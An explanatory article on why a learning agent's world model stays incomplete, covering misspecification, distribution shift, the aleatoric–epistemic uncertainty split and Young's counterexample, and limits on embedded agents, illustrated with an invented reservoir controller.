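# Why a learning agent's model of the world stays incomplete: irreducible uncertainty under distribution shift

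## What is a world model, and what can be uncertain about it?

A learning agent chooses actions, receives information about their results, and uses that information in later choices. To choose well, it needs a way to predict what will follow from each action, which is called its world model. In practice, world models are always incomplete. The laws that govern the environment may not be among those the agent can consider, its sensors may be unable to measure relevant quantities, and the numbers it does have may be slightly wrong. Research on these gaps, and on which of them an agent can ever close, draws on statistics, decision theory, causal inference and the theory of learning agents.

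### The agent and its model

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from reward. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo et al., 2026) describes the basic loop. At each decision time, the agent observes the state of its environment, selects an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things have gone better. The environment then moves to its next state. The environment is whatever generates these states and rewards in response to the agent. The history is the record of all states, actions and rewards so far. A policy is the agent's rule for assigning a probability to each available action, given the history.

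In an invented example, a controller runs a reservoir in a mountain valley. Every hour it reads a set of rainfall gauges and a gauge on the river that feeds the reservoir, then sets the gates of the dam. Its reward is high when the towns below have water and low when they flood. Its policy could be as crude as "open the gates fully whenever the inflow passes 60 cubic metres a second". Like most agents, the controller does not observe the whole state of its environment. It gets a few numbers from the gauges but does not observe changes in the ground, the streams or the weather over the next ridge. Researchers call such an environment partially observable.

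The term "world model" is less settled. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, observes that its technical meaning varies so much between research communities that progress under one definition may not be comparable with progress under another. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give the narrowest definition, a mathematical one. They define a world model as any approximation of the environment's transition function whose error stays within a stated bound. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. If closing one gate has a 0.9 probability of raising the lake within the hour, a model with an error bound of 0.05 may put that probability anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines the term more broadly, as any learned representation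 of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

A definition between these two is enough for asking what a model leaves out. A world model is what an agent uses, explicitly or implicitly, to predict how its environment responds to its actions. An explicit model is a separate component, such as a simulation of the river that the controller runs before it moves a gate. A model can also be implicit, with no component of its own. For example, a neural network trained only to set gates may still carry information in its weights about how fast the lake fills after a storm.

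A model can be incomplete without being faulty. As Zhu points out, it need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose, and a weather model works without describing the whole atmosphere. The reservoir controller can safely ignore the fish but not the snow.

### Hypotheses and how to score them

No learner considers every conceivable law. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of laws, or possible worlds, that it can consider. For the reservoir, this might be every formula that computes the inflow as a weighted sum of the last five days' rain. Learning then means finding the weights.

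A Bayesian learner assigns each hypothesis in the class a probability before it sees any data (the prior) and revises it as data arrive (giving the posterior). It uses Bayes' rule to do this, multiplying each hypothesis's old probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to what then happened, and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the controller has two hypotheses, equally probable at the start. The first gives a probability of 0.8 that a day with 20 millimetres of rain pushes the inflow past 50 cubic metres a second, and the second gives 0.4. If 20 millimetres fall and the inflow does pass 50, the first hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. After a second day with the same rainfall and outcome, its probability rises to four fifths.

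This arithmetic only moves probability among hypotheses already in the class, so no observation of the river can add a missing one. Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class, is therefore important. In *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant phrase this in Bayesian terms as the assumption that the prior gives at least some probability to the environment that generates the observations.

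When realizability fails, every hypothesis the agent can consider is false, and the class is misspecified. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses a slightly stricter condition, which requires the true process to lie outside the *closure* of the class, so that no sequence of hypotheses in the class comes arbitrarily close to it. Suppose the controller can only consider weights that are fractions, and the true weight is the square root of two. The truth is not in the class, but the stricter condition is not met because the controller can approximate the true weight as closely as it likes. The condition is met if the true inflow depends on temperature and no formula in the class mentions temperature, since no choice of weights can make up for the missing variable.

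Some false hypotheses predict better than others, and log loss is the usual way to score them. It is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of what happened. With natural logarithms, if an event occurs, a forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, a forecast of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and a forecast of zero has an infinite loss. The standard reason for preferring log loss, given in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018), is that it is the only score that both rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs and depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred.

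The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. For a true distribution p and a forecast q,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln [ p(y) / q(y) ],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. Say that in a certain kind of weather the river floods on 30 per cent of days, and the controller's model puts the chance at 10 per cent. A forecaster who quoted the true 30 per cent would lose 0.61 a day on average. The model loses 0.76, so the divergence is about 0.15 a day. The order of the two distributions matters: a model that put the chance at 30 per cent when the truth was 10 would lose only about 0.12 more than it had to.

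Regret measures how much worse an agent does than the best policy or predictor in a stated comparison set. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) measures it against a reference policy over a fixed number of time steps. If the best of ten fixed gate schedules would have earned 900 points over a hundred days and the controller earned 850, its regret against those ten schedules is 50. That regret would still be 50 even if an eleventh schedule, outside the set, would have earned 2,000.

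Regret is attractive because theorists can bound it without assuming realizability. As *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) describes, they can make no assumption about the environment and guarantee only that the learner competes well with a given class of strategies. Bayesian prediction has a guarantee of this sort, which MIRI's essay explains by treating hypotheses as experts whom the learner trusts to different degrees. If the prior gave some hypothesis, true or false, a probability of one in a hundred, the learner's total log loss will never exceed that hypothesis's total by more than ln 100, or about 4.6, however much data it sees.

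### When conditions change

A model learned under one set of conditions often has to serve under another. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the agent's data and those in which it acts. To see what can differ, write x for what the agent observes, such as the week's rain, and y for what it wants to predict, such as tomorrow's inflow. Their joint distribution is a product,

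P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

in which the first factor gives how often each input occurs and the second is the law that connects input to outcome.

In covariate shift, as *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) defines it, the first factor changes and the second does not. An unusually wet autumn brings the controller new inputs, but the same rain on the same ground still produces the same runoff. How much this harms the controller's predictions depends on the support of the old data, which is the set of situations their source can produce with positive probability. More days with 40 millimetres of rain cause little trouble if the records already include some. But if the old climate could not produce more than 90 millimetres in a day, the controller has to extrapolate when 150 fall.

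Concept shift is a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. For example, after a wildfire strips the slopes above the lake, rain that used to soak into the ground runs straight off it. The model's predictions will then be wrong even when rainfall is ordinary, because the model learned how rain drained before the fire.

Both of these changes can come from outside or from the agent's own actions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. Their main example is content recommendation, where the choice of content can change what users like or drive some of them away. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a hospital example of each change. A system that sorts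 incoming patients by urgency may alter when and how patients arrive without changing the link between symptoms and illness. A model that predicts which discharged patients will soon return may prompt follow-up care that keeps them at home, which changes the link the model learned between a patient's features and the outcome. An ageing population, by contrast, changes a hospital's data whatever software the hospital runs.

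Steady summer releases from the reservoir might lead farmers downstream to plant crops that need more water, so the controller's own policy would partly determine the demand it faces next year. Because this kind of shift depends on the policy, it changes if the controller changes its policy in response.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians commonly sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the agent knew the true data-generating process. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that process. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look up only the second answer.

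A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a learner that knows a coin is fair with one that considers every possible bias of the coin equally probable. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at one half, but they would respond differently to evidence. If the coin then comes up heads ten times in a row, the first learner still puts the chance at one half, while the second, by Bayes' rule, raises it to eleven twelfths.

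The flood forecast's loss divides in the same way. Even a forecaster who knew the true probability was 30 per cent would have an average loss of 0.61, so that part is aleatoric. The further 0.15 comes from not knowing the true probability, so it is epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty is usually described as the reducible part and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part, though where the boundary lies is disputed.

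### What the reservoir controller is missing

Suppose the controller has run the dam through several mild winters. It predicts most days well, but its model falls short in three ways.

The controller's records contain no snowmelt flood, and every formula in its hypothesis class computes inflow from recent rain, so none of them could predict one. On a warm, dry day in April, after the first heavy winter, the river's flow rises by 40 cubic metres a second. Ten more years of mild-winter records would have improved the controller's weights for rain but would not have prepared it for this flood. It needs a formula that includes snow and temperature, and evidence to fit that formula from a snow gauge, records from a colder valley, or the physics of melting.

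The controller also cannot measure how wet the soil is. Twenty millimetres of rain on dry ground adds 5 cubic metres a second to the river, and the same rain on saturated ground adds 25. If the two conditions are equally common and the gauges read the same in both, the best single prediction is 15, which is wrong by 10 every time. With more data, the controller can learn precisely how often each outcome occurs, but not which one is coming today. Considering more formulas that relate today's rain to the river would not help either, because today's readings do not contain the missing information. A soil probe would supply it. Past rainfall readings would supply part of it, because a week of steady rain makes saturated ground more likely, but how much more depends on sun, wind and vegetation, which the gauges do not record.

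Finally, the inflow gauge reads 0.1 cubic metres a second too high. This is half a per cent of a typical flow of 20, so no single reading would look odd. Suppose the gauge also has random errors of about 1 cubic metre a second. Over 10,000 independent readings these average out to roughly 0.01, but the offset stays at 0.1, so a longer record reduces the controller's estimated uncertainty around a figure that is slightly wrong. A technician can easily fix this by measuring the flow with a second, independent instrument and correcting the gauge. Until then, the controller counts water that never arrived, and the error accumulates over time.

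None of these remedies can replace another. Recalibrating the gauge lets it measure a snowmelt flood accurately but doesn't help predict the flood, and adding a soil probe doesn't correct the gauge's offset. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) makes a similar, more general point by separating the sources of epistemic uncertainty. Better optimisation reduces uncertainty from unstable training, and more data reduces uncertainty from a small sample. A misspecified model class requires new hypotheses or revised assumptions. When the conditions of use differ from those of training, more data from the training conditions does not help, and the agent typically needs new data, recalibration or domain knowledge.

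Whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on what is available to reduce it, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out. The obvious candidate is more training data, with the inputs and the hypothesis class held fixed, but a learner that can add a new input faces a different problem. Another century of readings from the same gauges would not reduce the controller's uncertainty about the soil, but installing a probe would. The term "irreducible" is therefore clear only when the writer specifies what cannot reduce the uncertainty, which might be more data from the same source, a new instrument or experiment, a larger hypothesis class, or any amount of computing power. An uncertainty that one of these cannot reduce may still be reduced by another.

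## Which uncertainty can more data remove?

The usual answer is that more data removes epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, and many researchers define the two terms this way. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), the most-cited version of this definition comes from a 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, which describes epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Recent work repeats the idea. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, states that epistemic uncertainty is expected to shrink as training data accumulate. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as uncertainty that additional data may reduce.

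The rule works for a coin of unknown bias because every toss is evidence about the bias that governs the next toss. It less obviously works when the data come from conditions unlike those the agent will face. The 2025 thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* also calls epistemic uncertainty reducible, but says this requires data that fairly describe all regions of operation, including rare events. Young works out what happens when the data don't meet that requirement.

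### A hidden bit that the data never touch

In Young's construction, every input belongs to region 0 or region 1. A single fair coin flip sets a hidden bit, J. Each label in region 0 is a fresh coin flip, independent of J, while every label in region 1 equals J. The learner knows these rules but not the value of J. It trains only on data from region 0 and must predict a label in region 1.

The reservoir controller could face the same problem. Suppose an old embankment upstream can withstand 90 millimetres of rain in a day, but nobody knows whether it can withstand more. If the controller's records include no day with more than 90 millimetres, it couldn't learn from even a century of them whether the embankment would fail in heavier rain.

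Information theory gives the standard way to split the learner's uncertainty. Entropy, written H, is the average log loss the learner expects when it forecasts with its own probabilities. Mutual information, written I, is how much the entropy of one variable would fall, on average, if the learner found out another. For a label Y, a hidden quantity J and data D,

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D),

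with each term averaged over the data sets the learner might have received. The left side is the total uncertainty. H(Y | J, D) is what would remain if the learner knew J, and researchers count it as aleatoric. I(J; Y | D) is what knowing J would save, and they count it as epistemic.

The learner gives each label in region 1 a probability of one half, so its total uncertainty is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Knowing J would remove all of this uncertainty, so the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is ln 2. Labels from region 0 are equally probable under either value of J, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of each value of J at one half, and the epistemic term stays at ln 2 however many of these labels the learner sees. A single label from region 1 reveals J and reduces the epistemic term to zero.

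Young concludes that the field's measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its definition. The measure, the mutual-information term, counts all the uncertainty here as epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is defined as uncertainty that more training data can remove, and no amount of data removes any of this. If aleatoric is the only other category, it must all be aleatoric, yet the aleatoric term is zero.

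The definition fails because it does not specify which data. Young supplies this with the idea of an acquisition class, a set of permitted plans for collecting observations. Uncertainty about J is irreducible if the agent may only draw more samples from region 0, and completely reducible if it may take one sample from region 1. Reducibility is therefore a property of a pair: an uncertainty and a permitted way of getting data. This leads to a division into three:

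- Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain if the agent knew J.
- Sample-reducible uncertainty is the part of the epistemic term that unlimited data from the same source would remove.
- Mechanism-reducible uncertainty is the part of the epistemic term that such data would leave, and that a richer set of plans, such as a new experiment, would remove.

Uncertainty about a coin's bias is sample-reducible, because more flips reduce it. Uncertainty about the strength of an embankment is mechanism-reducible, and someone could settle it by waiting for a bigger storm or by sending an engineer to drill a core.

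The division covers only possibilities that the learner's model already includes. Young's learner includes both laws that might hold in region 1 and assigns each a probability of one half. The reservoir controller's model did not include a snowmelt flood before one occurred, so its mutual-information term could not register that possibility.

Young contributes a proof that the measure and the definition conflict, and a calculation of what each kind of data is worth. It is not surprising that more data from region 0 cannot teach a learner about region 1, and Young does not claim to have discovered that the standard terms confuse where an uncertainty comes from with what can reduce it.

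### How many observations it takes

For that calculation, Young adds noise to region 1, so the label there differs from J with probability ε. When ε is 0.1, a learner that knew J would still have an average loss of 0.33 nats, which is aleatoric. The remaining 0.37 nats is epistemic, and data from region 0 never reduce it.

An observation from region 1 is now a good hint about J but doesn't settle it. Young proves that after k such probes the epistemic term is at most ρ^k, where

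ρ = 2√(ε(1 − ε)).

This number, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, measures how much the two possible label distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, in which case probing is useless, and 0 if they share no outcomes. At a noise level of 0.1 it is 0.6, so after ten probes the term is at most 0.6^10, or about 0.006 nats. The bound is loose for the first few probes. By Bayes' rule, a single probe reduces the term from 0.37 to about 0.15.

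In practice, a source of data seldom excludes a region completely. Suppose that a small fraction η of the training data comes from region 1. The textbook definition is then literally true, because enough data from this source will eventually remove all the epistemic uncertainty. But the number of samples required grows in proportion to 1/η. Young shows that at least a quarter of the original epistemic term remains as long as

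n · η · (1 − 2ε)² ≤ ½,

where n is the number of samples. If one observation in a million comes from region 1 and the noise is 0.1, this holds up to about 780,000 samples, which therefore leave at least 0.09 of the original 0.37 nats. About 46 per cent of data sets of that size would contain no observation from region 1 at all. To guarantee the 0.006 nats that ten direct probes guarantee, Young's upper bound requires nearly 13 million samples.

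In the textbook's defense, its rule assumes the same conditions in training and in use. If only one future query in a million falls in region 1, the agent's ignorance of J adds less than a millionth of a nat to its average loss. The counterexample matters when conditions shift towards region 1, or when a mistake there does far more harm than a mistake elsewhere, as it would for a dam.

### What a single observation is worth

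Young also derives an exact formula for how much an observation Z, from any source, reduces the epistemic term on average:

reduction = I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D).

I(J; Z | D) is the information the learner gains about J from Z. The subtracted term, I(J; Z | Y, D), is the information it would still gain from Z if it already knew the answer Y. The information that Y and Z together carry about J equals what Y carries plus what Z then adds. It also equals what Z carries plus what Y then adds. Setting these two sums equal and rearranging them proves the formula.

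The subtraction is needed because information about J may not help predict the label Y. Suppose J consists of two independent bits and Y shows only the first. A sensor that reads the second bit provides ln 2 of information about J, but it would provide just as much to a learner that already knew Y, so its value for predicting Y is zero. A sensor that reads the first bit also provides ln 2, but it would add nothing for a learner that already knew Y, so its value is the full ln 2. A common rule in active learning, where the learner chooses which data to collect, is to maximise information about the hidden quantity, which would rate the two sensors equally.

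The reduction can also be negative. In one of Young's examples, J and Y are independent fair bits and a sensor reports whether they match. Before the reading, knowing J would not help to predict Y, so all the uncertainty about Y is aleatoric. After the reading, the learner still cannot predict Y better than chance, but knowing J would now determine Y. The reading has turned ln 2 of aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty and left the total unchanged.

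Data from familiar conditions can have the same effect. If those data carry no information about J, the positive term in the formula is zero, so the epistemic term can only stay level or rise. In the two-region construction it stays level, because a label from region 0 is unrelated to J and to the label the learner has to predict. It can rise only if the familiar observations are correlated with the target.

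Young tests such a case with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. Two candidate laws behave identically for inputs between −3 and 3 and differ outside that range. The learner sees noisy points from inside the range and has to predict the value at 4. As the number of points grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic term rose at every step, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. More points sharpen the prediction each law makes at 4, so the two predictions overlap less and it matters more which law is true. At 8, which is too far from the points for them to constrain the curve much, the term stayed at 0.1155. For another pair of laws, which the learner could eventually tell apart using the data, the term rose until about 12 observations and then fell.

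These effects are small, occur in cases built to show them, and concern only one part of the learner's uncertainty. Young's heading for the result, that such data "never helps and strictly hurts", is true of the epistemic term but could mislead a reader about the forecast. New data cannot increase total entropy on average, so any rise in the epistemic term comes with a fall at least as large in the aleatoric term. The learner at 4 predicts better with 32 points than with 2, but it cannot use those points to find out which law holds.

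### Disputes over the two terms

Young assumes that mutual information is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty, but researchers disagree about this, as Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show in the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*. In their example, a learner has concluded that an event is either certain or impossible but doesn't know which. Young's learner has the same belief about region 1 in the noiseless case. Researchers who measure disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, as mutual information does, call this maximal epistemic uncertainty. Those who count the remaining hypotheses call it close to minimal, since only two are left. A third group measures how much training data lies near the input. Young's learner has none there, so this group would call the uncertainty high.

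Someone who counts hypotheses can therefore avoid Young's contradiction by rejecting the measure. But they would then have to report almost no epistemic uncertainty about a label, even though the learner can only guess it and one observation would reveal it.

Researchers similarly disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If a learner can only fit straight lines and the true relationship is curved, some error will remain however much data it gets. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, one school calls this error aleatoric because more data can't remove it as long as the learner is limited to straight lines, while another calls it epistemic because a learner that could fit the curve would not make it.

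Kirchhof and colleagues also report evidence that the usual estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty barely differ in practice. Another group found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates across a wide range of methods. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a failure of the estimators rather than of the concepts. Young's results are consistent with that explanation. They show that disagreement among separately trained networks, a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can fall to zero while the epistemic uncertainty itself does not change.

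Engineers have long treated the split as a modelling choice. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possible way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric otherwise. By this standard, the reservoir controller's uncertainty about wet soil changes from aleatoric to epistemic once somebody plans to install a probe. Kirchhof and colleagues apply the idea to a chatbot whose user asks when a film came out without naming a country. The uncertainty is epistemic while the chatbot can ask which country the user means, and becomes aleatoric when it decides to stop asking.

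Installing the probe also gives the model an extra input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a model with an extra input is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty goes up as aleatoric uncertainty goes down. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that which uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

Whether any uncertainty is aleatoric in an absolute sense is a question for physics. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) argues that in a deterministic universe, what looks like chance could result from choosing the wrong inputs. Haußmann and colleagues accept this for dice, whose rolls a sufficiently detailed model could predict, but not for radioactive decay. In standard quantum mechanics, the randomness of decay is part of the physical law, so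 no larger hypothesis class can remove it.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would replace the two terms. They start from a decision the agent has to make and a loss function that scores the result, and they define the agent's uncertainty as the loss it expects from the action it thinks best. If the controller thinks rain is equally likely to add 5 or 25 cubic metres a second, its uncertainty under squared error is 100, the variance. If it forecasts probabilities and is scored by log loss, its uncertainty is 0.69, the entropy.

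The reducible part is the expected fall in this loss as the agent collects unlimited data under a stated policy, and the irreducible part is the loss that remains. The split depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy for acquiring data. In Young's noiseless example, with log loss and Bayesian updating, the reducible part is zero if the policy is to sample region 0 and ln 2 if it is to sample region 1. Both papers make reducibility depend on the data source, but Bickford Smith and colleagues also make it depend on the learner. An agent that updates badly may keep uncertainty that a better one could remove with the same data.

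They describe a special case in which the policy stops mattering in the long run. The learner must be an exact Bayesian whose hypotheses include the truth, and its data must cover the input space densely. Young's learner meets every condition except coverage, and the lack of coverage alone makes its epistemic uncertainty permanent.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also regard the mutual-information term as only an estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall, and warn that it can be badly wrong. In Young's example, which is an extreme case, the estimate is ln 2, but uncertainty doesn't fall at all under the region 0 policy. For practical purposes, Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to ask how much a finite amount of new data would help. The source that visits region 1 once in a million samples supports this approach, because its long-run limit of zero doesn't describe the first 780,000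 samples. But to calculate the expected fall in uncertainty, the agent needs the true distribution of its future data. It doesn't have that, so it must simulate the data with the same model whose gaps are in question.

### Does "reducible in principle" rescue the definition?

Young expects most practitioners to object that they never meant the textbook definition literally, only that some data could in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty. On this reading, the counterexample does not refute the definition, because a label from region 1 is such data.

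This definition is consistent. Because it allows every possible way of getting data, Young grants that it coincides with the mutual-information measure, under which any uncertainty the agent could resolve by learning J is epistemic. But the definition was useful because calling uncertainty epistemic implied that the agent should collect more data, and that inference no longer holds. The controller could label its uncertainty about the embankment epistemic without being able to decide whether to keep recording rainfall or send an engineer.

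The phrase "in principle" also makes too much uncertainty count as epistemic. Someone with precise enough measurements of a coin's launch could predict how it will land, so the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty would become epistemic, and little besides quantum events would remain aleatoric. Anyone who still wants to call the coin toss aleatoric has to exclude measurements of its launch. That means specifying which ways of getting data are allowed, which is what Young asks for.

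Young's other reply is about what practitioners build. Some active-learning systems respond to a high epistemic estimate by collecting more samples from the usual source. Researchers validate new estimators by showing that the estimates fall as the data set grows, and at least one widely used estimator has that fall built into its formula. Each of these practices relies on the literal definition, whether or not its designers would say so. When the uncertainty is mechanism-reducible, the first practice collects data that cannot resolve it, and the other two favour estimators whose estimates fall even though the uncertainty has not.

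## Can an agent hold a complete model of a world that contains it?

Young's learner models both possible laws for region 1 and lacks only the observation that would decide between them. Many theories of rationality go further and assume that an agent can hold every possible world in its model. As MIRI's essay points out, an agent larger than its environment could do this. It could store an exact copy of the environment and compute the result of every course of action. If it didn't know which environment it was in, it could store all the candidates.

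An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models, so it is smaller than that environment. The reservoir controller, for example, is a computer in a building beside the dam, and a large enough flood would submerge it. There are three separate arguments that such an agent's model must leave something out, based on the agent's size, the way a world can respond to a model of it, and the amount of computation needed to work out what a model implies. None of them proves that an embedded agent cannot know the laws of its world.

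### Too few internal states

Consider a world of 30 bits, 10 of which make up the agent. The agent has 2^10 = 1,024 internal states, and the world has 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. Each internal state must therefore represent an average of 2^20 (about a million) world states. The agent makes the same predictions in all of them, however much they differ.

More memory lets an agent distinguish more world states, but never all of them. If the agent took up 20 of the world's 30 bits, each of its internal states would still correspond to about a thousand world states. Modelling itself leaves the agent less memory for the rest of the world, and an exact record of its own bits would use all of it.

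In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for agents of any finite size. They place the agent in a "universal-local" environment. "Universal" means the environment can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting state. "Local" means the same rule applies everywhere, and what a finite region does next depends only on the region and a finite boundary around it. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

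The agent is an "embedded automaton", a pattern that occupies a finite part of this environment. It reads inputs from some cells, writes outputs to others and updates an internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues show that when the agent's inputs make up its whole boundary, it is in the same position as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent in a partially observable environment.

Their Proposition 3 states that the size of the automaton's internal state space limits its capacity, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs it cannot produce. For example, if its input never changes, an automaton with 1,024 internal states must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps, and from then on it repeats. It can therefore never produce a pattern that takes 1,025 steps to repeat, whereas the environment, which has unlimited cells, can produce one.

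The proof adds two practical constraints. An automaton needs some minimum number of cells, so it cannot read or write arbitrarily small parts of its world. One automaton step may also span several environment steps, so the automaton generally observes the world more coarsely and more slowly than the world changes.

These results show that an embedded agent must treat some different situations alike, but they don't show that the differences matter. The reservoir controller does no worse for ignoring where the fish are. How much a size limit hurts an agent's performance depends on the question it has to answer, as Leung (2020) shows in *Learning in a Small/Big World*. Leung's learner has M memory states and receives an endless series of noisy signals about which of N possible states its world is in. A Bayesian with unlimited memory would eventually become certain of the state. Leung proves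 that the gap between this Bayesian and the best learner with M memory states shrinks exponentially as M/N grows, so an agent with enough memory for its question does almost as well as the Bayesian.

When memory is scarce, a learner may do better to ignore some possibilities. In one of Leung's examples, a learner with three memory states has to guess which of three equally probable laws is true. Suppose each signal names the true law with probability one half and each false law with probability one quarter. If the learner remembers only the latest signal, it is right half the time. It could instead ignore the third law and arrange its memory states in a line, with one end for each of the other laws and an undecided state in the middle. If it leaves the ends only rarely, it can be right almost 80 per cent of the time when one of those two laws is true. It is always wrong when the third is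 true, but its overall success rate is still about 53 per cent. This second design is better whenever the signals are noisy enough that each is less than three times as probable under the law it names as under the others, even though the learner has enough memory states to give each law one.

### When a small agent should keep learning

Lewandowski and colleagues present their work as formalizing the "big world hypothesis", which they credit to a 2024 paper by Javed and Sutton. According to this hypothesis, the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution. It should instead keep updating an approximate solution to suit its recent experience, which is called tracking.

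Tracking can help even when the laws of the world never change. Suppose the northern slopes above the reservoir pass 60 per cent of their rain to the river and the southern slopes pass 20 per cent. Storms hit one side for months, then the other. The controller measures only total rainfall and can store only one runoff figure. If the two sides get equal rain over time, a fixed figure of 40 per cent is right on average but wrong by 20 percentage points every day. A controller that re-estimates the figure from the last two weeks of data will be nearly right except just after a switch. A larger controller that stored both figures and recorded where each storm fell would not need to keep learning.

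*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's capacity as a cap on the mutual information between its internal state and its history. An agent that remembers everything may reach a point where new observations add nothing useful about the future. The same observations may still be informative to an agent with limited capacity, because it has discarded what would have made them redundant. Compared with a predictor that remembers the whole history, the limited agent incurs extra log loss from useful information it once held and dropped, and from useful information in new observations that it failed to take in.

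Kumar and colleagues also describe an exception. If every part of the history is equally informative about the future, an agent with full memory gains nothing by replacing old information with new, so it could stop learning without loss.

A finite agent that keeps learning doesn't accumulate knowledge forever. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) defines an agent as converged once the number of internal states needed to reproduce its behaviour from then on can no longer fall. A controller that settles on one gate setting forever needs only one state, while one that keeps re-estimating runoff always needs more. The second controller's number also stops falling eventually, so by this definition it converges while it is still learning.

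Lewandowski and colleagues go on to propose an objective under which an agent should never stop learning. They call it interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past),

where K is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. The sequences here are the agent's own inputs and outputs. An agent that repeats one action scores low, because its future is simple. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores low, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience.

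No algorithm can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They freeze one copy of the agent's predictor and let another keep learning. The score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's.

The paper's Theorem 2 states that finite capacity limits this score and that an agent pursuing it does worse if it stops learning. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, the agent's behaviour becomes regular enough for a fixed predictor to learn, and the score falls.

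The result holds for the predictor by construction, because the objective rewards learning itself. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent with a different goal, such as preventing floods, has to keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues describe their broader claim, that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation, as speculative and philosophical.

They tested the objective on neural networks that observed only their own previous actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, sustained a high score. Their actions formed a drifting wave, which a linear predictor could follow only by continually adjusting. Widening the layers raised the score slightly, while adding more layers raised it a lot. Networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero between layers, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable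 structure.

No network in the experiment had more than four layers. Training also had to work backwards through ten steps of the predictor's learning, and Lewandowski and colleagues think the resulting instability may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. The experiment had no outside environment, so it tested whether a network could keep adapting to its own behaviour and provides no evidence about how well either kind would model a large world.

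### A model that changes what it describes

An agent's predictions are also part of its world, and other parts of the world can respond to them. MIRI's example is a map of a road that is still under construction. If the builders see the map and always build a different route, no map of the final route can be correct, however big the mapmaker is. This argument applies only where something responds to the model and works against it. Other agents might do this, but the river doesn't respond to the controller's forecasts.

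In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players cannot both predict each other reliably and play to win. If Ann predicts that Bob will play rock, she plays paper. But if Bob predicts that she will play paper, he plays scissors, and Ann's prediction is wrong. If each player tries to simulate the other, the simulations never finish, because each contains the other.

Game theorists say that a prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives some probability to the way the other players actually behave. This is realizability applied to other agents, where it is harder to satisfy. Suppose two players consider the same class of strategies. Each player's best response to its own uncertainty may fall outside that class, and then neither has a true hypothesis about the other. Adding the missing strategies to the class changes each player's uncertainty and therefore its best response, which may again fall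 outside the class. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a broad class for which this doesn't happen.

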